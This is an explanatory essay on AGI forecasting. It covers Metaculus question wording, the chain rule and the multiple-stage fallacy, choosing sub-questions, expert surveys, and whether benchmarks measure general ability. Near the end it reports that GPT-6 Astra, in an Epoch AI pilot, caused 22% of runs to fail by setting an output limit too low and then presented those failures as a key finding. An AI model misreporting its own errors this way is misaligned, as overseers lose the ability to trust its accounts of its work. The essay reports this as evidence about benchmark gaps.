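When every condition has to hold, the arrival date *T* depends on the slowest of them:

*T* ≥ max(*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *T*₄)

Here *T*₁ to *T*₄ are the dates on which some system first meets each condition. *T* can be later than the latest of these dates because a single system has to meet all four conditions. If Mollick's count is right, three of the dates are 2020, 2023 and 2025, and the arrival date now depends on the game. The question would still be open even if GPT-4 had been twice as good at mathematics or had come out two years sooner.

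The chance that all four conditions hold by a given date can't be higher than the chance that the least likely one does. So if a forecaster's median date for the game condition is 2029, their median for the whole question can't be earlier than 2029, however confident they are about the other three.

The last condition to be met is also more likely than the others to be one that few people care about. Developers compete hard on coding and conversation because customers pay for them, but nobody pays for a system that can explore the pyramid in Montezuma's Revenge or for proof that a training set contains fewer than ten SAT exams. The game was a sensible choice in 2020 because it tested whether a system could learn from very little feedback. AI then developed in another direction, so meeting that condition became extra work that was no longer very informative.

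### The harder question

Matthew Barnett posted the second question on 23 August 2020. It asks for the first "general AI system", without the "weakly", and again requires one unified system. Manifold's copy of the terms and Longterm Wiki's summary give roughly these conditions:

- Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can send text, images and audio files. The judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine.
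- Assemble a model car, such as a 1:8 scale Ferrari, from instructions written for people, using suitable robotic hardware.
- Answer at least 75% of the questions correctly in every subject of MMLU, the collection of exam questions, and 90% on average.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each.

Barnett's terms fix several weaknesses in Anthony's. They describe the Turing test directly, so they don't depend on a particular contest continuing. They set no limit on training data, so outsiders don't have to check whether a model met one. They also drop the Atari game, and anyone with access to a model can run the two benchmarks.

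Each repair has a drawback, however. Both benchmarks are public, so without a limit on training data a high score may partly reflect memorized answers. The model car is now the odd one out, as the game was before, because it needs hardware that most AI developers don't build. A system that could do all the world's office work might not meet the conditions until there is a robot with dexterous enough fingers.

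The terms have evidently changed since 2020, because APPS came out in 2021. Updating a question can keep it current, but forecasts made before the change were about a slightly different event.

### One test in place of four

Barnett later called his own criteria out of date and offered what he considered a clearer and more thorough version. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) has a single condition, and he defined each word in it:

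- "Long" means that the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours.
- "Informed" means that all the judges, and all the people competing with the AI, have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails.
- "Adversarial" means that the judges try in good faith to expose the AI, while the human competitors try to show that they are human.

The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human competitors. With five human competitors, half the judges need to rank it above only one of them. If the judges couldn't tell it from a person, about one in six would rank it last by chance. It can still pass if three times as many rank it last, so the passing threshold is fairly lenient, although the rules on who takes part are strict.

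Because the question has only one condition, an irrelevant condition can't keep it from resolving. Metaculus's administrators decide whether a published test was well designed, and they try to exclude any test with cheating or conflicts of interest. The question's author doesn't choose the experts who settle a dispute. Manifold's *AGI When?* recommends Barnett's terms as a possible standard for its market.

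After the revision, somebody still has to run the test. A lab would have to find experts willing to spend hours as judges and competitors, and then train a model to impersonate a person, which few customers want.

Comparing Barnett's two questions gives a rough idea of how much the extra conditions matter. In October 2025, the Metaculus estimate was May 2029 for the long, informed Turing test and October 2033 for the harder four-part question, more than four years later, even though the Turing test in the four-part question is if anything easier. The model car condition may well account for much of the gap. But the gap could also come from who took part, since only 175 people had forecast on the single test, against about 1,800 on the four-part question.

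### What the forecasts have done

In early 2020, forecasters expected weakly general AI in about 2050. The Decoder reported that the estimate later moved to October 2042 and then, by spring 2023, just after GPT-4 came out, to January 2026. The estimate for the harder question fell from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. Most changes since spring 2023 have been much smaller.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI (harder question) |
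|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Around New Year 2025 | 11 December 2026 | – |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Probably late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| Early December 2026 | – | 15 April 2030 |

The date in the fifth row is an inference, because one copy of that Metaculus listing is dated July and another October. On 4 September, a reader of the blog run by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, noted that the Metaculus median for AGI was February 2033. That matches the June figure for the harder question, so the median most likely dropped to November 2030 after 4 September.

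If the October date is right, the listing's lower quartile for weakly general AI, 23 September 2026, had already passed. Forecasters were in effect giving about a one-in-four chance that a qualifying system had already appeared and that nobody had yet confirmed it. Anthony's backdating rule makes this belief coherent.

### Whether forecasters answer the text or its spirit

Forecasters who read the terms closely have to estimate when someone will bother to test a model on an Atari game, while those who read only the title estimate when AI will seem generally intelligent. Metaculus combines both kinds of answer into one median, and the forecasts contain signs of each.

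The first question's median date was about two years away at New Year 2025, in October 2025 and in June 2026, according to Metaculus's own pages and a later listing. Models improved greatly over those 18 months, so the gap would probably have shrunk if forecasters had been judging general ability alone. A constant gap fits better with forecasters waiting for a test that nobody had scheduled. This evidence isn't conclusive, since some forecasters may have become more doubtful about AI over the same period.

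Some traders have read the terms. Manifold's market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 was at 29% at one point, and one trader said they bet against it because of the Montezuma's Revenge and unified system requirements.

The reasons users give on Metaculus suggest the opposite. The site lets them list and vote on "key factors" that might change the date. In October 2025 the factor with the most votes on the first question was a Chinese war over Taiwan, and none of the top factors mentioned a game, an exam or a Turing test. In December 2026 the top factors shown on the harder question included funding, regulation, chip exports and a blog post predicting an intelligence explosion in 2027, and none was about assembling a model car.

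The harder question's median also fell by more than two years in the autumn, after GPT-6 Astra came out, though Astra has no obvious bearing on the model car requirement. Forecasters may have reasoned that better AI would speed up robotics, which is a sensible way to answer the question as written, or they may just have felt that AGI was closer.

Quoting either median as a forecast of AGI is therefore risky. A question's wording can also fail to match its intent in either direction. On the first question, a system can be far more capable than the conditions require and still not resolve it, as seems to have happened already. On the harder question, a system could meet the conditions without being AGI, because every task is short. In a survey of AGI forecasts that Longterm Wiki summarizes, Alvin Ånestrand warns that a system could pass the benchmarks and still not be able to act independently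 enough to replace workers. Traders in a tiny Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put a 76% chance on the market's creator not considering the system that resolves the question to be AGI.

Someone writing a new question could avoid part of the problem by having judges decide what AI is able to do, as Marcus and Brundage did for their bet, so that nobody would have to hold a contest or spend a week on an old video game. But forecasters would then have to predict the judges' decisions as well as the technology, and the judges could overlook other things besides a missing Atari result.

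## Splitting an AGI forecast into sub-questions

A forecaster who has to predict both the technology and the judges' decision can estimate them separately. If AI has a 60% chance of meeting a question's requirements by the deadline, and the judges have a 90% chance of recognizing this if it happens, the chance of both is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. Each estimate answers a sub-question, a narrower question whose answer bears on a larger one. Sub-questions are usually easier to research than "when will AGI arrive?", although combining their answers is difficult. Two people who disagree about the date can also use sub-questions to find out why.

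### Combining the probabilities

The chain rule gives the probability that several events all happen. For three events it is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(B | A) is the probability of B in a world where A has happened.

Suppose AGI requires five conditions, and a forecaster thinks each one individually has an 80% chance of holding by 2035. If the conditions are independent, each is still 80% likely given the others, and the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If either all five hold or none do, the chance is 80%. The forecaster therefore can't calculate the chance of all five from the individual estimates alone.

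An intermediate case is more realistic. Say AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each condition has a 95% chance of holding if progress is fast and 65% if it is slow. Each still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all five is now 44%. Each condition that holds is evidence that progress is fast, so the probability of the next one rises, from 80% for the first to 83%, 85%, 88% and 90%. Conditions for AGI often share causes such as computing power and investment. A forecaster who estimates each condition separately and multiplies the estimates, for example on one of Metaculus's four-part questions, will therefore probably get too low an answer.

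### Ten events before 2043

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders applied the chain rule to ten events. They wrote the paper for a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems already at work on a large scale for under $25 an hour, including the cost of any robot bodies. An AI that wrote best-selling books and advised governments would not count if it cost too much to run.

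| Event by 2043 | Probability, given the events above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
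| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The lowest estimate, 16%, depends on how much computation an AGI would need and how cost-efficient hardware would become. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guessed that an AGI would need about as much computation as a human brain, give or take a factor of 10,000, with a 20% chance that even this range was wrong. They also estimated that computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and would improve at most a hundredfold in 15 years. Removing this step raises the product of the estimates only to 2.5%. For the product to reach 10%, ten equally likely events would each need a probability of about 79%.

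Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low number, and they consider two ways this could have misled them. First, they could have overlooked other routes to AGI. They think their steps are generic enough to cover most routes, though they deliberately assume that AGI will run on ordinary semiconductor chips. Second, they could have estimated each step's probability without assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded. They reply that they made this assumption throughout. For example, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than we do today, and would also face more risk of war and regulation.

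Readers can't easily check whether each probability is adjusted enough for success on the other conditions. If AGI turns out to need little computation, running costs are more likely to fall below $25 an hour, and manufacturers also need to make far fewer chips. Success on cost is therefore evidence that production will be easy. The 46% probability for production is supposed to allow for this, but readers can't tell from the number how much it does.

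### How the software steps look now

The paper's doubts about software came largely from tasks that had proved harder than experts expected. Robots still walked badly in 2023, a decade of work had not produced a working simulation of a worm with 302 neurons, and car companies had repeatedly promised self-driving cars within a few years. Some of this evidence is now out of date. Driverless taxis, for example, carry paying passengers in several American cities, though the paper's standard was a driver as good and as cheap as a human.

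Sixty percent now looks low for the first step. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. At roughly that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They based this forecast partly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. A superhuman AI researcher would presumably have a good chance of finding the algorithms for transformative AGI in the 15 years left before 2043.

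There is less evidence on the second step, which concerns speed of learning. Planned Obsolescence reports that Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours in June, not far from what a typical ten-year-old would need. But video games give feedback that is quick and easy to get. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were thinking of skills such as driving, where a learner has to act in the world and wait for the results.

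If both software steps were certain and the other eight estimates stayed the same, the product would still be only 1.7%. But those eight estimates should change, because they depend on when the software arrives. If it arrives in 2027 rather than 2041, engineers have 15 years to build robots and factories instead of almost no time, but AGI also has more time to provoke a war. The condition "by 2043" doesn't distinguish between these cases, so anyone who updates the software steps has to reconsider all the others.

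### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, argues that people should not forecast this way at all. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, or about 2% overall. By the time Trump had passed the first four, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

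Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, thinks Silver probably failed to condition on the earlier stages. A Trump who had already got through four stages was a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August. People may make this mistake even when they know to condition on earlier stages, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds less than seeing it happen.

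Forecasters can also treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. For example, if AGI could transform the economy through office work alone, it might not need cheap robots to have the effect Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were asked about.

Even a forecaster who lists the right stages may be reluctant to give any of them a very high probability. If there are ten stages and the forecaster gives each one 80% because 95% sounds overconfident, the product falls from about 60% to 11%. Anyone who wants an event to look unlikely can lower the result further by adding more stages. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) also argues that multiplying stages gives answers that are systematically too low.

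Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had used the method to estimate the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death to revive them later, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one route was far likelier than the rest. Before calling the method a fallacy, he wanted to see more cases where people had used it and whether it had helped them. A commenter defended part of Yudkowsky's criticism, noting that Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, cryonics might have become a large and successful industry, which would also make revival more likely. Adjusting about 30 probabilities for such possibilities would be daunting.

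The chain rule still gives the correct product, however small, if the probabilities are properly conditional and the events are necessary. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders dealt explicitly with conditioning and alternative routes, so their forecast is most exposed to the problem of reluctance. Six of their ten estimates lie between 40% and 70%, and for the first two they give "Hard to say" as part of the reason. A probability near the middle is an honest way to express ignorance about one event, but multiplying several of them produces a very confident conclusion.

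A forecaster can just as easily make the opposite mistake. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that listing many ways an event could happen can make it look likely. If ten independent routes to AGI each have a 15% chance of success, there is an 80% chance that at least one succeeds. Tversky and Koehler (1994) found in *Support Theory* that people tend to give an event a higher probability when its description spells out the ways it could happen. A forecaster can guard against both mistakes by splitting the question once into obstacles and once into routes, then looking for the cause if the two answers are far apart.

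### Similar questions with very different answers

The wording of the pieces can matter as much as the arithmetic. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and randomly divided them between two questions about machines overtaking people:

- When will unaided machines be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers?
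- When will machines be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers?

Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not employers adopted it. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached a 50% probability in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

An occupation is either a complicated task or a collection of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for all tasks should therefore be no earlier than the date for all occupations, but more than one survey has found the reverse. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* gives 2061 for tasks and 2136 for occupations in the 2016 survey, and 2060 and 2164 in the 2022 survey.

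Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. Respondents may have included physical work in occupations but not in tasks, or they may have thought about adoption despite the instructions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for all occupations, the occupations group also considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last that machines could do. Thinking about difficult cases first may have led them to give later dates. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* favors an explanation based on what people imagine a "task" to be, perhaps something narrow and well specified like the survey's examples.

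The 2116 figure is also shaky because of how the survey asked its questions. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so any result after the 2070s relies on extending their curves. The other half gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. This difference alone doubled the expected wait for machines that could do every task, from 17 years when people named years to 34 when they gave probabilities.

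Most people who report on these surveys mention only the question about tasks, so 2047 has become the better-known date. One reanalysis combined the two questions and got 2073.

A later survey used a more detailed definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the April–May 2026 round of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, the public, and superforecasters, who have exceptional records at predicting events. The panel's AGI question requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labor.

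The institute then split the forecast in two. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. Together, these answers imply a probability of only about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050, so that year should not be quoted as the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. The 50% point falls between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because the two medians may come from different experts. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

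Asking what a panel will decide can also cause confusion. An earlier round asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The institute reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025) objected that these are different quantities. Someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 77% "moderate" is also sure that "rapid" will not be the majority view. The institute later corrected the wording, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

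### Finding sub-questions worth asking

Many sub-questions are easy to settle but would hardly change anyone's view of AGI. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) gives AI forecasters some rules for writing better ones. Each sub-question should have an uncertain answer, differ from the others, and be understandable to a colleague who has never seen the main question.

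Before it ran the panel, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested a more elaborate method. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Their main question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, but the method could also work for forecasting when AGI will arrive. Each person gave a probability for the main question, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability substantially. The answers form a tree whose branches show how the probability changes if an event does or does not occur. The researchers turned the events into 75 precisely worded questions, and eight superforecasters rated them.

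McCaslin and colleagues rated each question by its value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance and considers two questions. The first is about an event that has a 50% chance of happening and would move the forecast to 60% if it happened and 20% if it did not. The second is about an event that has only a 2% chance of happening and would move the forecast to 90% if it happened, but lower it by about one point if it did not. The forecaster expects the first answer to move the forecast by 20 points and the second by about two, so the first question is much more useful.

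McCaslin and colleagues use a more formal version, which one can interpret as the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove. A standard measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no event with probability *p* is its entropy:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 at a probability of 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. The forecaster starts at 40%, where the entropy is *H*(0.4) = 0.97. After the first question is answered, the average entropy is (*H*(0.6) + *H*(0.2)) / 2 = 0.85, so the answer removes about 13% of the uncertainty. The answer to the second question removes less than 2%.

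The real questions removed much less. The table lists the three highest-rated questions from the interviews and the three highest-rated from a comparison set of ten popular AI questions on forecasting sites.

| Question | Source | Average share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Do AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their money? | Interviews | 3.55% |
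| How much revenue does deep learning bring in? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Does research on controlling superhuman AI succeed? | Forecasting sites | 0.28% |
| Does a machine pass the Turing test in a well-known bet? | Forecasting sites | 0.27% |
| Does anyone emulate a brain? | Forecasting sites | 0.23% |

Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. For later questions they were 11 times as informative, but with so few forecasters the difference could have been due to chance. The comparison is also a little unfair to the forecasting sites, whose users choose questions for interest rather than for their bearing on extinction.

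The ratings varied a lot between people. Several high averages depended on one person with a strong opinion, and for every question at least one person expected to learn little or nothing. A quick first round of ratings, meant to remove weak questions, did not predict the experts' later ratings well. As a check, the researchers had kept one low-rated question, about AI systems making purchases by themselves, and it came second among the experts' questions for 2030. The measure also records only how much people expect to change their minds, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 onward whether they do.

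People who disagree about AI may need different sub-questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people worried about AI mostly cared about whether researchers could align it with human intentions, while skeptics wanted to see demonstrations of harmful abilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a similar disagreement about AGI dates between Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. A crucial difference is how much they think benchmarks show about progress toward AGI. They could agree on every future benchmark score and still disagree about the date, so a sub-question about scores would not bring their forecasts much closer together.

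A forecaster can also split the problem into quantities instead of yes-or-no events. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. They previously based this forecast on METR's time horizons, but nobody knew what horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. They now prefer uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they estimate how fast the amount above 1 is doubling. If uplift is 1.5 and the excess doubles every six months, uplift reaches 3 after a year. The forecaster still has to decide how much uplift would be enough, but uplift is much more closely related to the event than success on a set of test tasks is.

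### Whether sub-questions make forecasts more accurate

Psychologists have tested decomposition mostly on simpler problems, in which people estimate an unknown number either directly or by multiplying estimates of its parts. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental decomposition*, found that splitting the problem helped when the number was extreme and very uncertain, but often reduced accuracy otherwise. Part of the benefit probably comes from overestimates of some parts cancelling underestimates of others. In a long chain of AGI conditions, errors from caution all lower the final estimate, so the benefit may not carry over.

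Forecasters have done reasonably well on some narrow questions about AI. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in its 2025 exercise was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. But this accuracy did not help determine whose AGI date was better, because in the survey that Epoch AI analyzed, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

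Since then, progress has often been faster than forecasters expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts less so. Todd's own forecast from March 2025 had split AI progress into four drivers, including better training and better software around models, and predicted that all four would keep working through 2028. They have so far, but he underestimated their combined effect, and his numbers for the end of 2026 were too low. On the institute's panel, the median expert predicted in spring 2026 that the longest 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

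Ajeya Cotra's ten predictions for 2026 are a small test of the same kind. In January she chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing each harder one. In August she scored the predictions, with help from two AI models, in *Hurtling through 2026* on her newsletter Planned Obsolescence.

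| Area | Easier task (80%) | By 13 August | Harder task (20%) | By 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a short film of festival standard | Not done |
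| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure, or an excellent visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal would publish | Ambiguous |

If Cotra's probabilities were right, AI should reach about five of the ten milestones by the end of December. By mid-August it had clearly reached two and arguably reached two more, which is compatible with her forecasts being accurate or somewhat too cautious. She judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had expected, with mathematics furthest ahead.

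In the same January post, she also forecast much larger changes, including when a leading AI company could fire all its human technical staff without slowing down by more than 25%. She did not think the early successes should automatically raise those probabilities, because she had chosen the ten tasks partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI.

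## Whether passing the tests shows general intelligence

Cotra observes that easily specified tasks tend to be easier for AI, which is a problem for tests as well as forecasts. Testers need tasks with clear instructions and scorable results, but they want to draw conclusions about work that often has neither. AI systems have repeatedly passed such tests years before they had the ability the testers cared about.

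### Why AI passes the test before it has the ability

For decades many researchers treated chess as a proxy for thinking, because playing well seemed to take foresight and judgment, and nobody could dispute who had won. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching about 200 million positions a second, but it could only play chess. The bar exam is a similar proxy for legal practice. GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam in 2023, but at the end of 2024 Marcus and Brundage still thought writing a persuasive brief without inventing cases was hard enough to include among their ten tasks.

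There is a simple reason to expect this order. Anyone fit to practice law can pass the bar exam with some revision, so a system fit to practice law could pass it too. But a system might also pass in some other way. Therefore

*T*(test) ≤ *T*(ability)

where *T*(test) is the date on which AI first passes and *T*(ability) is the date on which it can first do the real thing. This assumes that having the ability is enough to pass, which isn't always true. Metaculus's question on weakly general AI also needs somebody to bother with an old Atari game, so AI could have the ability for years before it passes.

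How much a pass proves depends on how often systems without the ability would also pass. Suppose that 20% of the people who sit an exam can do the job, that 90% of those pass, and that 10% of the others pass too (the numbers are invented). Someone who passes then has a 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 69% chance of being able to do the job. Now suppose that 20% of AI systems can do the job and 90% of those pass the same exam, but 70% of the others also pass. A system that passes then has only a 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.56) = 24% chance of being able to do the job.

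One cause of such passes is training on similar material. A language model has read more past papers, model answers and case summaries than any law student could, so a new question will often closely resemble one it has seen, even if nobody leaked the exam. Examiners can use factual questions as a sign of understanding because human candidates have limited time to read and forget much of what they read. These limits don't apply to a model in the same way.

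Developers also optimize for the test. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching a high school student to the SAT. A developer can inflate a score even without training on anything like the test. Suppose it builds ten versions of a model, each with a true score of 70, and chance varies each result with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the ten results will be about 74.6 on average, and the developer will want to release and advertise that version.

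The remaining cause is that testers leave out whatever is hard to grade. A lawyer has to find out what a client really wants and decide whether to settle, but both skills would be hard to grade consistently across thousands of candidates. This makes the other two causes worse. If a program can score a task, a developer can also use that program to train a model on millions of similar tasks, so AI tends to improve fastest at the work that is easiest to test.

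### How benchmark designers justify their tests

Construct validity is a matter of degree, and psychologists look for several kinds of evidence of it. For the accounting test, an examiner could ask accountants whether the tasks cover the whole job, and check whether people with high scores go on to do better work. Scores should also correlate with those on other accounting tests (convergent validity) and not depend much on unrelated skills such as typing speed (discriminant validity).

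In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often designers of language-model benchmarks provide such evidence. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and kept 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. An AI model narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a set of questions about each.

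| What the designers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Used human ratings for at least some answers | 13.0% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Gave any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with those of similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
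| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

The definitions were often less helpful than the top row suggests, because 47.8% of them concerned something with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". Designers also relied on readily available data, about 12% of them entirely and another 27% in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will handle large numbers, which are difficult for language models.

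These counts are approximate. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also ends before ARC-AGI-3 and the Remote Labor Index, which both include human comparisons and have more realistic or less familiar tasks than most older benchmarks. But newer tests still have problems. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that when the research group Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October, it verified one, found three flawed, and did not have enough information to judge the other four.

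Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) is a good example of how to argue for a proxy. To test whether AI can learn on the job, the researchers had models play Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game, up to 30 times in a row while taking notes. They chose an obscure game so that the models would know little about it from training, and one with almost no spatial reasoning so that trouble with images would not explain a low score.

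GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no sign of improving with practice. They rarely tried different decks of cards, and they kept making the same tactical mistakes. All three stayed far below the score of an experienced player, who got about 20 out of 21. But Epoch AI guesses that beginners would score between 0 and 8, and expects that the models' first games were better than many beginners'. A single-game test might therefore have placed the models ahead of most newcomers and missed their inability to learn. Newer models scored a little higher than older ones, but only because they started from a higher level.

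ARC-AGI-3 and the Earthborne Rangers test are both supposed to measure learning in unfamiliar games, so their results should agree if both tests are valid. They did agree in the first half of 2026, when GPT-5.5 scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning. If Astra also improves over 30 games of Earthborne Rangers, that would be good evidence that both tests measure learning. If its thirtieth game is no better than its first, its ARC-AGI-3 score probably reflects something narrower, such as skill at working out short puzzles.

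### Equal on benchmarks, unequal at work

The most direct way to check a proxy is to compare it with what it is meant to measure. Epoch AI has done this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. It graded AI models by hand on tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles.

Anson Ho, a researcher there, made the first attempt in February 2026, and AI failed every task. By October, Hong and colleagues had expanded the project to six models and 11 tasks. The graders used rubrics, which list what they would expect from a human employee's work. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led, each meeting 65% of the rubric items. They were also close on the index, at 166 and 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

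In November, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on tasks from Epoch AI's work and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two models roughly tied on the index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index. So from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's models gained roughly eight points on the index but apparently did not improve at Epoch AI's work. This comparison is loose because the tasks may have changed between the two rounds.

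Models that tie on the index can still differ widely on individual benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Lee's breakdown puts it behind on software engineering, 164 to 167. An employer who needed a programmer and looked only at the overall score would have chosen the wrong model. The gap at work could also be partly due to the small number of tasks. With 11 tasks, an average gap of 17 points is 187 points in total, and very large differences on two or three tasks could account for all of it. The graders' expectations matter too, and few organizations do quite the same work as Epoch AI.

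The kinds of mistakes the models made are perhaps better evidence that benchmarks omit something. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the tested models too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In November, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt, and prefer their own output to better work by people. A benchmark with a fixed question and a known answer would catch few of these faults, because its author has already decided what is worth finding out.

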